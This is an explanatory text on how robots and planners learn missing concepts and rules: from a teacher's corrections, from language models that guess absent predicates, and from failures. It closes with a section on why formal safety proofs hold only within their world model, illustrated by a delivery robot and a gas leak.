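*Learning to Assemble Novel Structures with Unfamiliar Parts under Semantic Constraints* (Park, Lascarides and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes a robot that builds toy trucks in a simulator while a teacher watches and corrects it in English. The robot can plan with new words as soon as it hears them, whereas a planner cannot use the new words that researchers train into a frozen language model. Lascarides also worked on the coffee robot, whose expert gave advice in a formal language.

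The truck builder starts with no concepts for parts or types of truck, no knowledge of how parts fit together, and no rules about which combinations are allowed. It can already pick things up, join them, make plans and recognise colours. Park (2025), in *Exploiting Generics During Interactive Task Learning*, contrasts this with the usual setting in machine learning, where a system may have to learn what a ladder looks like but already has "ladder" on its list of concepts. The ladder's appearance is then a known unknown, whereas ladders are an unknown unknown for the truck builder because it has no concept of them.

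Some of the rules the robot has to learn are pure convention. For example, dump trucks in this toy world must not have yellow parts, even though yellow parts fit them. Park and colleagues call such rules semantic constraints. The robot cannot discover them by trying to join the parts, because the parts do fit together.

### Building one dump truck

Suppose the robot has already built some plain trucks and a container truck, which also has a dumper (a tipping load bed). An episode might then go like this.

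1. The teacher asks for a dump truck. The robot has no entry for that term and replies that it doesn't know what a dump truck is.
2. The teacher defines it: "A dump truck is a truck with a dumper." This is enough because the robot knows both "truck" and "dumper". If it also had to learn how new parts fit together, the teacher would build a dump truck in front of it and name the parts along the way.
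3. The robot tries to plan, but it isn't confident that any object in view is a dumper. It asks, "Is there a dumper on the table?" The teacher points to one, and the robot stores its appearance as another example.
4. The robot starts to join a yellow chassis centre, the middle piece of the truck's frame, to the front piece. They fit, but the teacher interrupts and asks what it was trying to do.
5. The robot names the two parts it meant to join. If it had mistaken one part for another, the teacher would now correct the name. Here both names are right, so the robot must be missing a rule.
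6. The teacher points to a different chassis centre, tells the robot to use that one instead, and adds: "Coloured parts of a dump truck must not be yellow."
7. The robot adds the rule to its knowledge and plans again. The new plan avoids yellow cabins and yellow fenders as well, although the teacher corrected only the chassis centre.

The robot detects two of these gaps without help, first when it hears an unfamiliar word and then when it can't find a part it needs. It can't detect the missing rule because, as in Sharma and colleagues' setting, a missing constraint makes its model too optimistic, so it rates the forbidden plan as highly as any other.

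### From an English sentence to a constraint

One of the rules in the toy world is "All fenders of fire trucks are red." A parser, with some hand-written rules to tidy its output, turns this into first-order logic:

```
∀x ∀y  fireTruck(x) ∧ fender(y) ∧ have(x, y)  →  red(y)
```

The symbol ∀ means "for every", ∧ means "and", and → means "if … then". The formula means that every fender on a fire truck is red.

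The planner uses answer set programming, a kind of logic programming in which a solver searches for sets of facts that satisfy a list of rules. A second translation step puts the sentence into that form:

```
violated(c) ← fireTruck(X), fender(Y), have(X, Y), not red(Y).
```

The arrow now points from the conditions to the conclusion, the commas mean "and", and c is the number of the constraint. A plan violates constraint c if it puts a fender on a fire truck and the solver cannot derive that the fender is red.

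The word `not` follows the closed-world assumption, so a fender whose colour the robot can't recognise counts as not red, and the robot will leave it alone. A ban, however, can let unrecognised parts through. The rule for dump trucks has `yellow(Y)` among its conditions, so it won't exclude a yellow part whose colour the robot fails to recognise. For the same reason, a delivery robot with an unreliable gas sensor would be safer with the rule "enter only places that the sensor shows to be clear" than with a ban on places with gas.

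Other rules require a truck to have something. "Missile trucks have a green fender" becomes:

```
violated(c) ← missileTruck(X),
              #count{ Y : fender(Y), green(Y), have(X, Y) } = 0.
```

Here the solver counts the green fenders on truck X, and the plan violates the constraint if there are none. The planner treats the two kinds of rule differently. It never accepts a plan with a non-red fender on a fire truck, because it can always leave that place empty. But a plan with empty places may lack a required part, so a missing green fender only subtracts 30 points from the plan's score. Rejecting such plans would rule out many sensible partial plans, including those that lead the robot to ask where the missing part is.

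Park and colleagues list 21 rules for the toy world, and the solver combines them without further help. One rule is that a truck's fenders and chassis centre must not have the same colour. Since a fire truck's fenders are red, its chassis centre can't be red. A fire truck must also have a white part, and only fenders, cabins and chassis centres come in colours, so the solver can work out, without being told by the teacher, that either the cabin or the chassis centre has to be white.

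### Why showing is not enough

Suppose the teacher had only swapped the yellow chassis centre for a red one. The rule might cover this type of chassis centre, any chassis centre or any coloured part. It might forbid yellow or require red, and it might apply to dump trucks or to all trucks. The swap fits all 12 possible rules (3 × 2 × 2). A second swap, from yellow to blue, would eliminate the six that require red, but the robot would still not know which parts or trucks the rule covers.

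The robot's task is even harder if it lacks a concept the rule depends on. If it had never come across the term "chassis centre" or seen one, the true rule might not be among the candidates. Park and colleagues point out that an agent can't infer a rule about a concept it doesn't know exists.

The robot learns conventions from sentences, but it still learns positions from demonstrations, because details such as the exact angle at which two parts meet are hard to put into words.

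### Three stores

The robot keeps pictures, words and rules in separate stores, and each kind of remark changes only the stores it concerns.

| What the teacher provides | What the robot stores | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| A word the robot has never heard | The word, linked to a new internal symbol | The robot can use the symbol in rules and questions |
| "This is a dumper" | A positive example of a dumper | The robot trains a new classifier for dumpers |
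| "This is not a quad cabin" | A negative example of that type of cabin | The robot trains a new classifier for quad cabins |
| "Coloured parts of a dump truck must not be yellow" | A constraint on dump trucks | The next plan obeys it |

A large pretrained vision network, which never changes, converts each object in view into a list of numbers. Each part concept has its own small classifier, which uses those numbers to classify an object as that part or not. Training a classifier takes only a few examples and does not change the others. Rules need no training, because the planner uses the current list of rules whenever it makes a plan.

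Separate classifiers also let the robot notice an unfamiliar part, because every known type can get a low score. A single classifier that divides a total probability of 1 among the known types has to assign a new part to one of them. In one version of the experiment, the robot shares no words with the teacher and uses these low scores to decide that a part in a demonstration is new. It sometimes mistakes a familiar part for a new one, or a new part for a familiar one.

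When the robot encounters a new type of part, it also picks one up, looks at it from several angles and builds a three-dimensional model of it. The symbol "dumper" then has an appearance and a shape as well as a role in rules, whereas Sharma and colleagues' `pred_1` had only a role in rules.

"Dumper" is a primitive predicate, because the robot could not identify dumpers using any combination of its earlier symbols. "Dump truck" is closer to a defined predicate, since the robot can identify one by its parts.

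### Rules against single corrections

Park and colleagues compared four versions of the robot to find out which kind of teaching helps most. They generated 30 datasets of 40 building tasks each, or 1,200 tasks for every version, with 22 types of part and 6 types of truck. In the first five tasks of each dataset, the robot had to build a plain truck and was given only suitable parts. Later tasks kept introducing new types of truck and part, along with distractors, which are parts that fit but would break a rule.

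The main measure was cumulative regret, which here is the running total of errors. Five things counted as one error each:

- trying to join parts that don't go together
- joining parts at the wrong angle or position
- using a distractor
- failing to recognise a part it needed, so that it had to ask
- running out of planning time because too many parts were uncertain

The versions differed in what the robot could learn from the teacher:

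| Version | Understands names of parts | What it keeps after breaking a rule | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared words | No | The single correction | Far more than the others |
| Names only | Yes | Nothing | In between |
| Names and corrections | Yes | The single correction | No reliable difference from names only |
| Names and rules | Yes | The teacher's rule | Fewest |

Park and colleagues plot the totals but do not tabulate them. The curves for "names only" and "names and corrections" nearly coincide, and their 95% confidence intervals overlap. The curve for the robot that learned rules stays below both.

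This robot's advantage must come from planning rather than from better recognition of parts, because the three versions that understood names had similar F1 scores. Park and colleagues used this score to measure recognition. It combines the share of the robot's identifications that are correct with the share of the actual parts it finds. The breakdown of errors by type fits this explanation, since the robot with rules used fewer distractors as it gained experience. It also needed fewer collision checks, because the planner discards forbidden combinations before it works out how to join the parts.

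The single corrections helped little because they were so specific. In an example from Park and colleagues, the teacher replaces a blue quad cabin with a red hemtt cabin (the other type). The robot learns only not to put a blue quad cabin on a dump truck when a red hemtt cabin is available, so the correction has no effect if the available hemtt cabin is green. Chassis centres come in three types and five colours, so each of the three yellow ones has 12 possible replacements that aren't yellow. The robot might need up to 36 corrections to learn what the rule against yellow implies for chassis centres alone.

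Corrections can also mislead the robot when a rule concerns two parts together, as eight of the 21 rules do. One such rule is that fenders must not match the chassis centre. Suppose the robot puts a red fender on a truck with a red chassis centre, and the teacher swaps it for a blue one. The stored correction includes the red and blue fenders but not the chassis centre. If the next truck of that type has a blue chassis centre, a red fender would be the right choice, but the correction would count against it.

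This version is a weak comparison, however, because it does not generalise. A better learner could compare several corrections and keep what they have in common. If the teacher had replaced a yellow cabin, a yellow fender and a yellow chassis centre, colour would be an obvious candidate for the rule. Park and colleagues leave this to future work. Their result shows that memorised corrections cannot replace rules, but a robot might still be able to work out the rules from them.

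The measure also counts all errors equally, whether the system asks where the dumper is or uses a forbidden part. For a robot near a gas leak, asking a question would be far better than breaking a rule, so a designer would want to give rule-breaking more weight.

### When rules help a robot to see

In the truck builder, information flows from vision to planning but not back, so a new rule cannot improve the robot's visual recognition. In two earlier papers, the same three researchers used general statements to improve recognition.

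*Interactive Acquisition of Fine-grained Visual Concepts by Exploiting Semantics of Generic Characterizations* (Park, Lascarides and Ramamoorthy, 2023) describes teaching a simulated robot to tell similar wine glasses apart. When the robot first confuses two types, it asks how they differ, and the teacher might answer, "Brandy glasses have short stems." In the paper's worked example, the robot gives a glass a probability of 0.61 of being a brandy glass and 0.62 of being a burgundy glass. (It judges each type separately, so the two needn't add up to 1.) It is also 0.90 confident that the stem is short. The teacher's statement raises the probability of a brandy glass to 0.91 and leaves that of a burgundy glass at 0.62.

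The second figure stays the same because the statement, taken literally, doesn't mention burgundy glasses. But as an answer to "How are they different?", it implies that burgundy glasses don't have short stems. A robot that drew this further conclusion did better. The scores below are for mean average precision, which measures how well the robot ranks true examples of a type above other glasses, with 1 as the maximum:

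| What the robot learns from | Three types, 30 training examples | Five types, 60 training examples |
|---|---|---|
| The correct name after each mistake | 0.529 | 0.426 |
| Names and the literal statements | 0.750 | 0.582 |
| Names, statements and what they imply about the other type | 0.805 | 0.681 |

In the task with three types, the literal-minded robot mistook 91% of brandy glasses for burgundy glasses, but only 30% of burgundy glasses for brandy glasses. For the robot that drew the further conclusion, these figures were 24% and 19%.

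The glass robot could already recognise stems and bowls with about 98% accuracy, and judge attributes such as "short" with about 86%. In *Learning Visually Grounded Domain Ontologies via Embodied Conversation and Explanation*, a paper for the AI conference AAAI, Park, Lascarides and Ramamoorthy (2025) tested a robot that was worse at recognising parts. This robot had to identify types of toy truck without building them, and it started with no concepts for those types. If it wrongly called something a dump truck, the teacher asked why, and the robot might answer that it had seen a dumper and point to it.

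The robot's answer shows the teacher which kind of mistake it made. If the object isn't a dumper, the teacher says so, and the robot stores it as a negative example. If it is a dumper, the mistake is in the robot's knowledge, so the teacher explains that container trucks have dumpers too and that the two types differ in their cabins. If the robot can't explain its answer, the teacher tells it which parts distinguish the two types.

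Park and colleagues compared a robot that learned only from names and pictures, one that also learned rules, and one that learned rules and explained its mistakes. Each went through 30 sequences of 120 trucks. With four types of truck that differed only in their loads, the robot that explained its mistakes made the fewest and the one without rules made the most. All the differences were significant (p < 0.000001), even though the robots initially recognised parts with only about 75% accuracy.

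With five types, two of which differed only in their cabins, the order changed. Starting from the same 75%, the robot that learned rules without explaining itself did worse than the robot with no rules. Park and colleagues suggest that the two types of cabin were too hard to tell apart. The rules could lower accuracy because a robot that judges a load and a cabin independently, getting each right 75% of the time, gets both right only about 56% of the time. The robot also relied heavily on its rules, with a setting of 0.99 out of 1, so a misjudged cabin could overrule a correct judgment of the whole truck.

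Explanations repaired most of the damage, because they led the teacher to correct the robot's idea of the cabins. The robot that explained itself did slightly better than the one without rules. Its advantage over the robot with unexplained rules was significant when part recognition started at 75% (p = 0.015) or 89% (p = 0.005), but not at 98% (p = 0.187), where little was left to correct.

For the delivery robot, a rule about gas depends on the accuracy of the sensor behind `gas(p)`. If the sensor is poor, adding a correct rule could make the robot behave worse, for example by sending it on needless detours. If the robot can report which reading made it turn back, the technician can tell whether to fix the rule or the sensor.

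### What the simulator and the teacher supply

Park and colleagues simplified the truck-building task to isolate the effect of the teacher's rules. The simulator gives the robot the exact outline and position of every object, and a perfect controller carries out its movements. Demonstrations are already divided into basic actions. The conversation follows a fixed pattern, and the teacher is a program. The parts the robot needs are always on the table. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the method would work with a real arm, a cluttered workshop or a person who phrases things freely.

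The vision network's fixed output limits what the robot can learn to recognise. If two kinds of part produce the same numbers, the robot can't learn to tell them apart, however many examples it sees. This is the merged-states argument applied to the robot's perception.

The teacher also knows every rule and states it correctly, and the robot has no way to withdraw a rule. Suppose a teacher said by mistake that all coloured parts of a dump truck must be blue. The planner never breaks such a rule, so if the only cabins on the table were red, it would leave the cabin's place empty and report that a part is missing.

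Even correct statements can become too strict when translated. People who say that dump trucks have dumpers don't mean that a dump truck stops being one when its dumper falls off. Park and colleagues note in their 2023 paper that logic programs can express exceptions with conditions such as `not abnormal(X)`, McCarthy's device, but they did not use it there. The truck builder's rules have no such condition either.

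Another difficulty, as with the coffee robot's expert, is that help comes late. The teacher states a convention only after the robot starts to break it. Five of the 21 rules define types of truck, so the robot can learn them when it gets a new goal, but it would have to make 16 mistakes to hear all of the other 16. This does no harm with toys, because the robot can use another part, but with a gas leak the correction would come too late. The logic would allow a teacher to state a rule in advance, and the planner would obey it from the first plan. But the teacher would have to foresee that the rule will matter, whereas in the experiment the robot's mistake reminds the teacher to state it.

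## Robots that propose their own new concepts

The truck builder's teacher had to notice each missing rule and put it into words. Some researchers have tried to automate this work. They first had robots find missing actions through trial and error, and more recently have asked language models to suggest what is missing from a planner's vocabulary.

### From trial and error to language models

In 2019 the US defence research agency DARPA began a programme on AI systems that must cope with unannounced changes. A year later the researcher Pat Langley called for more work on open-world learning, in which an agent notices that its environment no longer behaves as its model predicts and then repairs the model. Two programs from Tufts University, SPOTTER and RAPid-Learn, deal with missing operators. When the planner finds no plan, a learner tries out actions until it reaches a situation from which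 the planner can finish the task. The record of what changed on the way can become a new operator.

In *A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds*, Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues built a learner of this kind into a larger agent. The agent has to craft a pogo stick in a game like Minecraft. Evaluators altered the game in 288 ways, many of which they kept secret from the developers. In one altered game, the agent can get rubber from a tree tap only by breaking the tap. Over 864 tournaments, the agent achieved its goal 64.4% of the time without the learner and 66.6% with it. Each version had only one run, so this small difference could be due to chance. The learner helped more in four smaller tests that logical inference alone could not handle, raising success by 5 to 59 percentage points.

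Adding another component, which predicts what other characters will do, lowered the overall figure to 61.9%. Goel and colleagues suspect that the learner's experiments changed how the other characters behaved. The new component then flagged this behaviour as novel, which led to more experiments. They also acknowledge that the agent can capture only what its existing forms of representation can express.

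In *Novelty Adaptation Through Hybrid Large Language Model (LLM)-Symbolic Planning*, Lu, Lorang and colleagues (2026) compared trial and error with asking a language model. In their hardest task, a simulated robot arm has to make coffee, but the coffee pod is in a closed drawer and the robot has no operators for drawers.

1. It asks the language model for one new operator that the robot could use in the current state, such as `open-drawer`. It samples five answers and keeps the most frequent one.
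2. It takes the operator's preconditions from the facts that hold in that state. The language model lists the effects in order: the gripper holds the drawer, then the drawer is open.
3. It searches for a plan that includes the new operator. If it finds none, it moves on to the states the robot could reach next and asks again. Here it also needs `pick-up-from-drawer`.
4. Once it has a plan, the robot learns the movements by reinforcement learning. The language model writes three candidate reward functions for each effect, and the program drops the least successful ones during training.

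| What is new | Language model finds the operators | Trial and error finds a way through |
|---|---|---|
| A lid on the pot | 10 of 10 runs | 10 of 10 |
| A round peg holding the nut the robot needs | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| An open box holding the coffee pod | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| A closed drawer holding the coffee pod | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The language model took between 45 seconds and 11 minutes on average, while the failed searches ran for up to a million steps, which took more than seven hours. The robot then learned the five new skills with success rates of 89% to 100%. In Halpern and colleagues' theory, an agent's prospects depend on the chance that each attempt reveals the missing action, and the language model greatly raised that chance. If each run on the drawer task has a 70% chance of success, three independent runs would all fail only 2.7% of the time.

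Lu and colleagues assume that the existing predicates are enough to define every missing operator. Their robot already had the predicate `open` and could recognise a drawer as a kind of container, and the simulator gave it the exact state of every object. A delivery robot using the same method might learn to use the service lift, but it would still represent the corridor as being in the same state with or without gas.

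### Looking for a zero-sugar drink

Xiao and colleagues let the set of predicates grow too. In their system HUME, a language model suggests objects, properties and effects of actions that may be missing, and a planner finds ways for the robot to check these suggestions while it carries out the task.

One test in a real home used the instruction "Deliver a zero-sugar drink to the table". The home had three similar cans, one in the fridge, one on the coffee table and one on the kitchen island. Only the can on the island was sugar-free. The robot had a map of the furniture and appliances, but its model contained no drinks and no predicate for sugar content.

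1. The language model translates the instruction into a logical goal: some object is a drink, is zero-sugar and is at the table.
2. The program compares the goal with the robot's model and finds that a drink and the predicate `zero_sugar` are missing. The language model classifies each missing predicate either as a fixed attribute or as an effect that some action could produce, such as "heated".
3. The language model makes its guesses. Each one comes with a condition under which the robot could check it:

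```
h1:  drink1 is in the fridge
     check when:  the robot is at the fridge, and the fridge is open

h2:  drink1 is zero-sugar       (depends on h1)
     check when:  the robot is holding drink1
```

4. The program adds the guesses to the model, along with an action for checking each of them. The planner can now find a complete plan: go to the fridge, open it, check h1, pick up the drink, check h2, go to the table and put the drink down.
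5. The robot carries out the plan. It found a can in the fridge, picked it up and photographed it from four sides. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, judged that it was an ordinary drink.
6. The program recorded that h2 was false and asked for new guesses. The next one was the kitchen island, where the robot put down the first can, picked up another and confirmed that it was sugar-free. It then took this can to the table.

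The placeholder `drink1` works much like the hypothetical apple in Jiang and colleagues' system. But `zero_sugar` is a new primitive predicate, because nothing in the robot's old vocabulary distinguishes the cans.

HUME can also predict what an action does. When the robot had to turn off the living-room light, it found two switches on a panel. It pressed the first, drove to the living room, saw that the light was still on and went back to press the second. In another demonstration, a robot had to set a microwave to defrost for 40 seconds. The language model predicted that each press of a button would add 10 seconds, so the original plan had four presses. The display showed that the first press had added only 5 seconds, so the program corrected the predicted effect and planned again.

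To make the robot check its guesses early, the planner assigns a penalty of 10 to an action on an object with an unconfirmed guess and 1 to the same action on any other object. For example, the penalty for putting down a drink falls from 10 to 1 once the drink has been checked. Each plan covers only the favourable result of each check. If the result is unfavourable, the program makes new guesses and a new plan.

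This optimism keeps planning fast. Suppose the robot lacks m facts that can each take k values, has b actions to choose from and needs d steps. Xiao and colleagues estimate the work for the two approaches as

```
planning with the uncertainty at every step:    (b × k^m)^d
planning separately for each set of guesses:    k^m × b^d
```

With two unknown facts, three values for each, four actions and five steps, the first formula gives about 60 million and the second gives 9,216. But a planner that assumes every guess is right can't compare the harm that different wrong guesses would do.

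### How much the checking helps

Xiao and colleagues compared three ways of handling the language model's guesses: ignoring them, treating them as facts, and checking them. They tried each with a classical planner and with a language model that wrote the plan directly.

| Setting | Planner | No guesses | Guesses treated as facts | Guesses checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated blocks | Classical | 0% | 42% | 87% |
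| Simulated blocks | Language model | 28% | 36% | 69% |
| Simulated homes | Classical | 0% | 65% | 82% |
| Simulated homes | Language model | 31% | 49% | 57% |
| Real home | Classical | 0% | 27% | 93% |
| Real home | Language model | 27% | 27% | 87% |

In the block tests, the robot had to find out which machine makes a block hot, wet or clean. The simulated homes had eight household tasks in five houses, and the real home had five tasks, with three trials of each. Without guesses, the classical planner scored zero because its model contained no way to reach the goals.

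In the real home, checking raised the classical planner's successes from 4 to 14 out of 15, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Without checks, the robot might put the first remote control it found into the cabinet, although the instruction asked for the one with a red button. The choice of planner mattered much less there, since the language model succeeded in 13 trials with checks, only one fewer than the classical planner. The classical planner took more direct routes, scoring 0.86 to the language model's 0.60 on a measure that also penalises detours and has a maximum of 1.

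These figures measure only planning, because the researchers let the robot retry movements that failed at random and reset the scene if it dropped something. The checks could also fail. In one trial, the vision-language model misidentified a fish burger as a chicken burger, and the robot carried on with the wrong one. The robot's grip can also hide the feature it needs to see, such as the red button. If the language model leaves the checking condition empty, as in a prompt example about a toaster making bread toasted, the program treats the guess as true without checking it.

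A person also supplied the missing concept, perhaps without realising it was missing, by including "zero-sugar" in the instruction. Xiao and colleagues assume that the instruction will always name the object types and predicates the model lacks. The language model guesses where such an object might be and how to recognise it. For future work, they propose using failures during a task to identify concepts the instruction doesn't mention.

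### Spilt milk and changing homes

An earlier system, LASP, also learned from failures in this way. *Language-Augmented Symbolic Planner for Open-World Task Planning* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes tests of LASP on simulated kitchen tasks. In one task, the robot has to heat milk that is in a bottle. The planner has a predicate for "microwave-safe", and the bottle isn't microwave-safe, so the robot has to pour the milk into something else. But the planner has no concept of a container, so its pouring operator accepts any object as a target, and the robot pours the milk over a sandwich.

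The program gives the language model a description of the mess and prompts it for possible causes. One output is that the robot should have poured the milk into a container, which leads to the precondition "the target must be a container". The program then prompts the language model to check whether the existing predicates can express this. The output is no, so the program adds `is-container`. It finds the most similar property in the simulator, `can-contain-liquid`, and copies that property's values for the objects in the planning model. The planner still finds no plan, because no object on its list is both a container and microwave-safe. The program then gives the language model a choice of a cup, a plate and a knife. The language model selects the cup, and the planner finds a 13-step plan.

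LASP completed the milk task in 85% of its runs. Three methods that relied on a language model to write the plan completed it in 0%, 0% and 20%. LASP failed when the language model correctly described the missing concept in English but wrongly classified the new precondition as expressible with the planner's existing predicates.

The experiment was easier than a real kitchen in two ways. The simulator already held the true values of `can-contain-liquid`, so the new predicate needed no sensor or classifier. GPT-4 also wrote the error descriptions, and its input included the condition that the robot had failed to meet, whereas a camera in a real kitchen would record only the spilt milk.

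LASP tries one possible cause after another and tests each by carrying out a new plan, so a wrong diagnosis can lead to another milk spill. The omission was more serious in four of the nine test cases, where the robot's model lacked the rule that it must not pick up objects too hot for it to handle. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their system updates its knowledge only after an error, whereas people can also learn from a manual or a demonstration, or think ahead.

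*SCOPE* (Zhan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) combines learning from errors with exploration. A vision-language model builds a symbolic description of a simulated home and either explores further or writes a plan. A second program checks the plan step by step against the description, and then the robot tries it out. Errors found at either stage lead to corrections. For example, if the robot fails to pick up an object, the system may add to the description that the object is not graspable. A memory also records which predicates tend to be missing and which actions tend to reveal them.

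In homes where new requirements kept appearing, SCOPE completed 87.6% of the tasks in the simpler scenes of one benchmark, compared with 56.3% for NESYC, an earlier system with a classical planner. When only the robot's own actions changed the homes, NESYC was slightly ahead, with 90.1% to 88.2%. SCOPE also adds fewer kinds of information than LASP does. It extends the PDDL file that lists objects and facts, which is separate from the file that defines predicates and operators.

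In the changing homes from the same experiments, SCOPE's descriptions let a classical planner find a valid plan in 89% to 96% of tasks, but they included only 52% to 69% of the predicates that the benchmark or experts had marked as relevant. A long run of successful deliveries would therefore be weak evidence that a robot's model has no important gaps. About 4% to 6% of the relevant predicates that SCOPE introduced or revised were wrong, compared with 14% to 16% without the feedback and the memory.

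### A gas leak that nobody asks about

The strongest argument for using a language model is that it provides a huge stock of human concepts with little extra work. In Sreedharan and colleagues' *Montezuma's Revenge* tests, most of the classifiers needed about 1,800 labelled examples per concept. HUME needed none for "zero-sugar", because the vision-language model could already answer questions about drink labels. In the block tests, making and updating guesses took 7.6 seconds per round, and a language model can be queried repeatedly without tiring anyone. The experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. SCOPE's success rate rose from 76.8% with a small open-weight model to 86.5% with GPT-4o, so newer models would probably do better.

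On the morning of the leak, none of the systems would have queried a language model about gas before the delivery robot set off, even though any of these models could explain what a gas leak is.

| System | When it looks for something missing | On the morning of the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | The planner finds no plan | The planner finds a plan through the corridor |
| HUME | The goal contains a term the model lacks | "Take the parcel to the lab" contains no such term |
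| LASP | An action fails | The robot is already in the gas |
| SCOPE | The agent explores, or a plan fails a check or a trial | The plan passes the check, and the camera shows a normal corridor |

A designer could have the program ask a language model before every trip, "What might make this corridor dangerous?" A current model would almost certainly list gas, along with wet floors, loose cables, smoke and much else. Such a list has no natural end, as McCarthy's river crossing showed. If the model named 40 hazards and each check added 0.5 units, the checks would add 20 units to every trip, twice what ignoring the gas adds on average. To choose which hazards to check, the robot would need estimates of how likely and how harmful they are. Xiao and colleagues gave HUME only three levels of belief (true, false and unknown) because they found that language models don't yet give reliable probabilities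 for their own guesses.

The designer could query the language model once, while designing the robot, which would take less computation than querying it before every trip. The designer could then go through the 40 hazards, add symbols and sensors for the most serious, and accept the risk of the rest. The language model would help the designer extend the robot's vocabulary rather than extend it alone.

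Some dangers depend on local facts that are in no training text. A language model's training text may describe thousands of gas leaks but not the badly repaired pipe in this corridor. The model is even less likely to suggest that opening door d3 sets off the sprinklers because of an electrician's mistake. The technician may know about both the pipe and the door. Xiao and colleagues list questions to people, manuals, earlier demonstrations and the robot's own long-term memory as further sources of hypotheses. A danger that nobody has recognised is harder to identify. A language model might arrive at it by combining familiar ideas, but the four experiments with language models did not test this.

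Even a correct suggestion can lead to a dangerous test. Suppose someone tells a robot with HUME to take the parcel to the lab by a route without gas. This names the missing concept, so the language model can guess that the corridor is free of gas. In Xiao and colleagues' examples, the robot looks for an object, or checks what a desk is made of, by going to the place. A similar check here would send the robot into the corridor to find out whether it is safe. The planner would not reject this, because it leaves out the unfavourable result of every check and applies the same penalty for relying on an unconfirmed guess about gas as for one about sugar. Once the robot was inside, the vision-language model might confirm the guess from an image of a clean corridor.

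Xiao and colleagues mention a similar case, in which a robot goes through an unfamiliar door to check something and cannot open it from the other side. They also warn that HUME may be too optimistic when decisions involve risk. HUME has no symbol for a test that is itself harmful, so a designer would have to supply rules for avoiding one. The designer could require the robot to check for hazards from outside the room, and only with a sensor that can detect them. Without such a sensor, the robot would have to treat the room as dangerous or ask someone.

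### Testing an addition against the old tasks

If programs can add symbols by themselves, someone has to decide which additions to keep. Quartey proposes judging an addition by whether it gives the planner more useful choices without changing what the existing symbols mean. Researchers would check this by testing the robot on new combinations of skills and on tasks it could do before the change.

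Preserving meaning can be stated exactly for predicates. Let f map each world state to the old model state, and let f′ map it to the new one. An addition preserves the old meanings if

```
p is true in f′(w)  exactly when  p is true in f(w)
        for every old predicate p and every world state w
```

A robot could then follow any of its old policies by ignoring the new symbol, as long as its actions stay the same. A gas predicate passes this test because it splits states of the old model without changing the truth of `open(d2)` or `at(corridor)`. A predicate for the colour of the corridor walls also passes, but it fails the other half of Quartey's criterion because no delivery depends on the colour.

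The gas predicate is useful because it lets the robot choose differently on different mornings. On a morning with a leak, the planner has fewer routes to the lab than it had without the predicate, so "useful choices" can't simply mean more plans.

A new skill can accidentally change the meaning of an old symbol. Suppose the delivery robot learns to nudge doors and records `open(d2)` whenever the door has moved. Even if the door is only slightly ajar, `open(d2)` will satisfy the precondition of the robot's older `move` operator, and the robot will get stuck. Quartey argues that a condition should mean the same thing whichever skill brings it about. In this case the robot needs either a stricter test for `open` or a second predicate, `ajar`.

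A new precondition can also make an old task impossible without changing any predicate's meaning. LASP's rule that the robot may pour liquid only into a container prevents it from soaking a sandwich in milk. If the same robot used to water the plants, and the simulator doesn't classify plants as containers, the planner would no longer find a way to water them. LASP stops once it completes the current task, so nobody would notice the problem until the next time someone asked the robot to water the plants. Repeating the old tasks after each addition would reveal it sooner.

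Passing the old tests would not show that the vocabulary is now sufficient, because the old tasks may never involve what is still missing. Quartey therefore also suggests tests in which researchers leave out relevant objects, hide conditions or change the instructions, to see whether the robot recognises that its model is inadequate. These tests should include things that no instruction mentions, because, as Quartey points out, information can affect a task even if the instruction doesn't refer to it. The HUME experiments don't meet this standard, because their instructions named the missing concepts. LASP's tests come closer, but the researchers who built the system also chose what to remove. Goel and colleagues used a stricter test, in which evaluators kept their changes secret from the developers, but it came before systems used language models to guess what was missing.

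## Safety guarantees that hold only within a model

Tests can cover only a small share of the situations a robot will meet, so some researchers want developers of powerful AI systems to prove mathematically that a system is safe before deploying it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out this approach. Its 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Joseph Halpern, who also worked on the theory of MDPs with unawareness.

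AI has been compared with bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but a deeper theory of engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Test results can go out of date. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without help, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, but that estimate holds only while the traffic stays the same. Other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to such cars.

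### What the proof is about

A guarantee of this kind has three components:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect the world.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier checks that the system meets the specification in the world model, and produces a proof or a bound that others can check.

The system that proposes a plan can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the verifier can check the plan itself. The world model need not assign a single probability to each outcome either. It can allow a whole set of possible behaviours, and the proof must then hold for all of them:

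```
for every behaviour d that the world model allows:
    P( the plan violates the specification, if the world follows d )  ≤  ε
```

If the real world follows one of the allowed behaviours, the real chance of a violation is also at most ε. Otherwise, the proof sets no limit on that chance.

### A correct proof and an explosion

Suppose the delivery robot's designer specifies that the robot must not injure anyone, and gives the world model a predicate `injured(x)`. In the model, the robot can injure people only by colliding with them. The verifier proves that the plan to go through the corridor has at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing an injury per trip.

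As before, gas is in the corridor on 1% of trips. Suppose one in ten drives through the gas causes an explosion that injures someone. The real chance of an injury is then at least 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 per trip, a thousand times the bound. Over 250 trips, the bound allows a risk of about 0.025%, but the real risk is about 22%. Every step of the proof is correct, but the proof applies to a building without gas, because the model treats mornings with and without a leak as the same.

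In this example, the harm at least has a symbol. If the designer had specified only that the robot must not collide with anyone, an explosion would not violate the specification, even if the model included gas.

Dalrymple and colleagues' definition requires the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification. By that standard, the robot's certificate isn't a valid guarantee. But the verifier cannot detect the problem, because it checks the plan only against the model it has. Someone with other knowledge of the building has to judge whether the model leaves anything out.

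Dalrymple and colleagues also give a simple way to allow for errors in the model. If a plan is certain to meet the specification in the model, and the model is wrong with a probability of at most δ at each step, the plan will meet the specification in reality for n steps with a probability of at least (1 − δ)ⁿ. If each trip counts as a step and δ is 1%, this lower bound falls to 37% after 100 trips, however rigorous the proof. The formula is sound, but a designer who has never thought of gas has no good way to estimate δ.

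### Wider models and backup controllers

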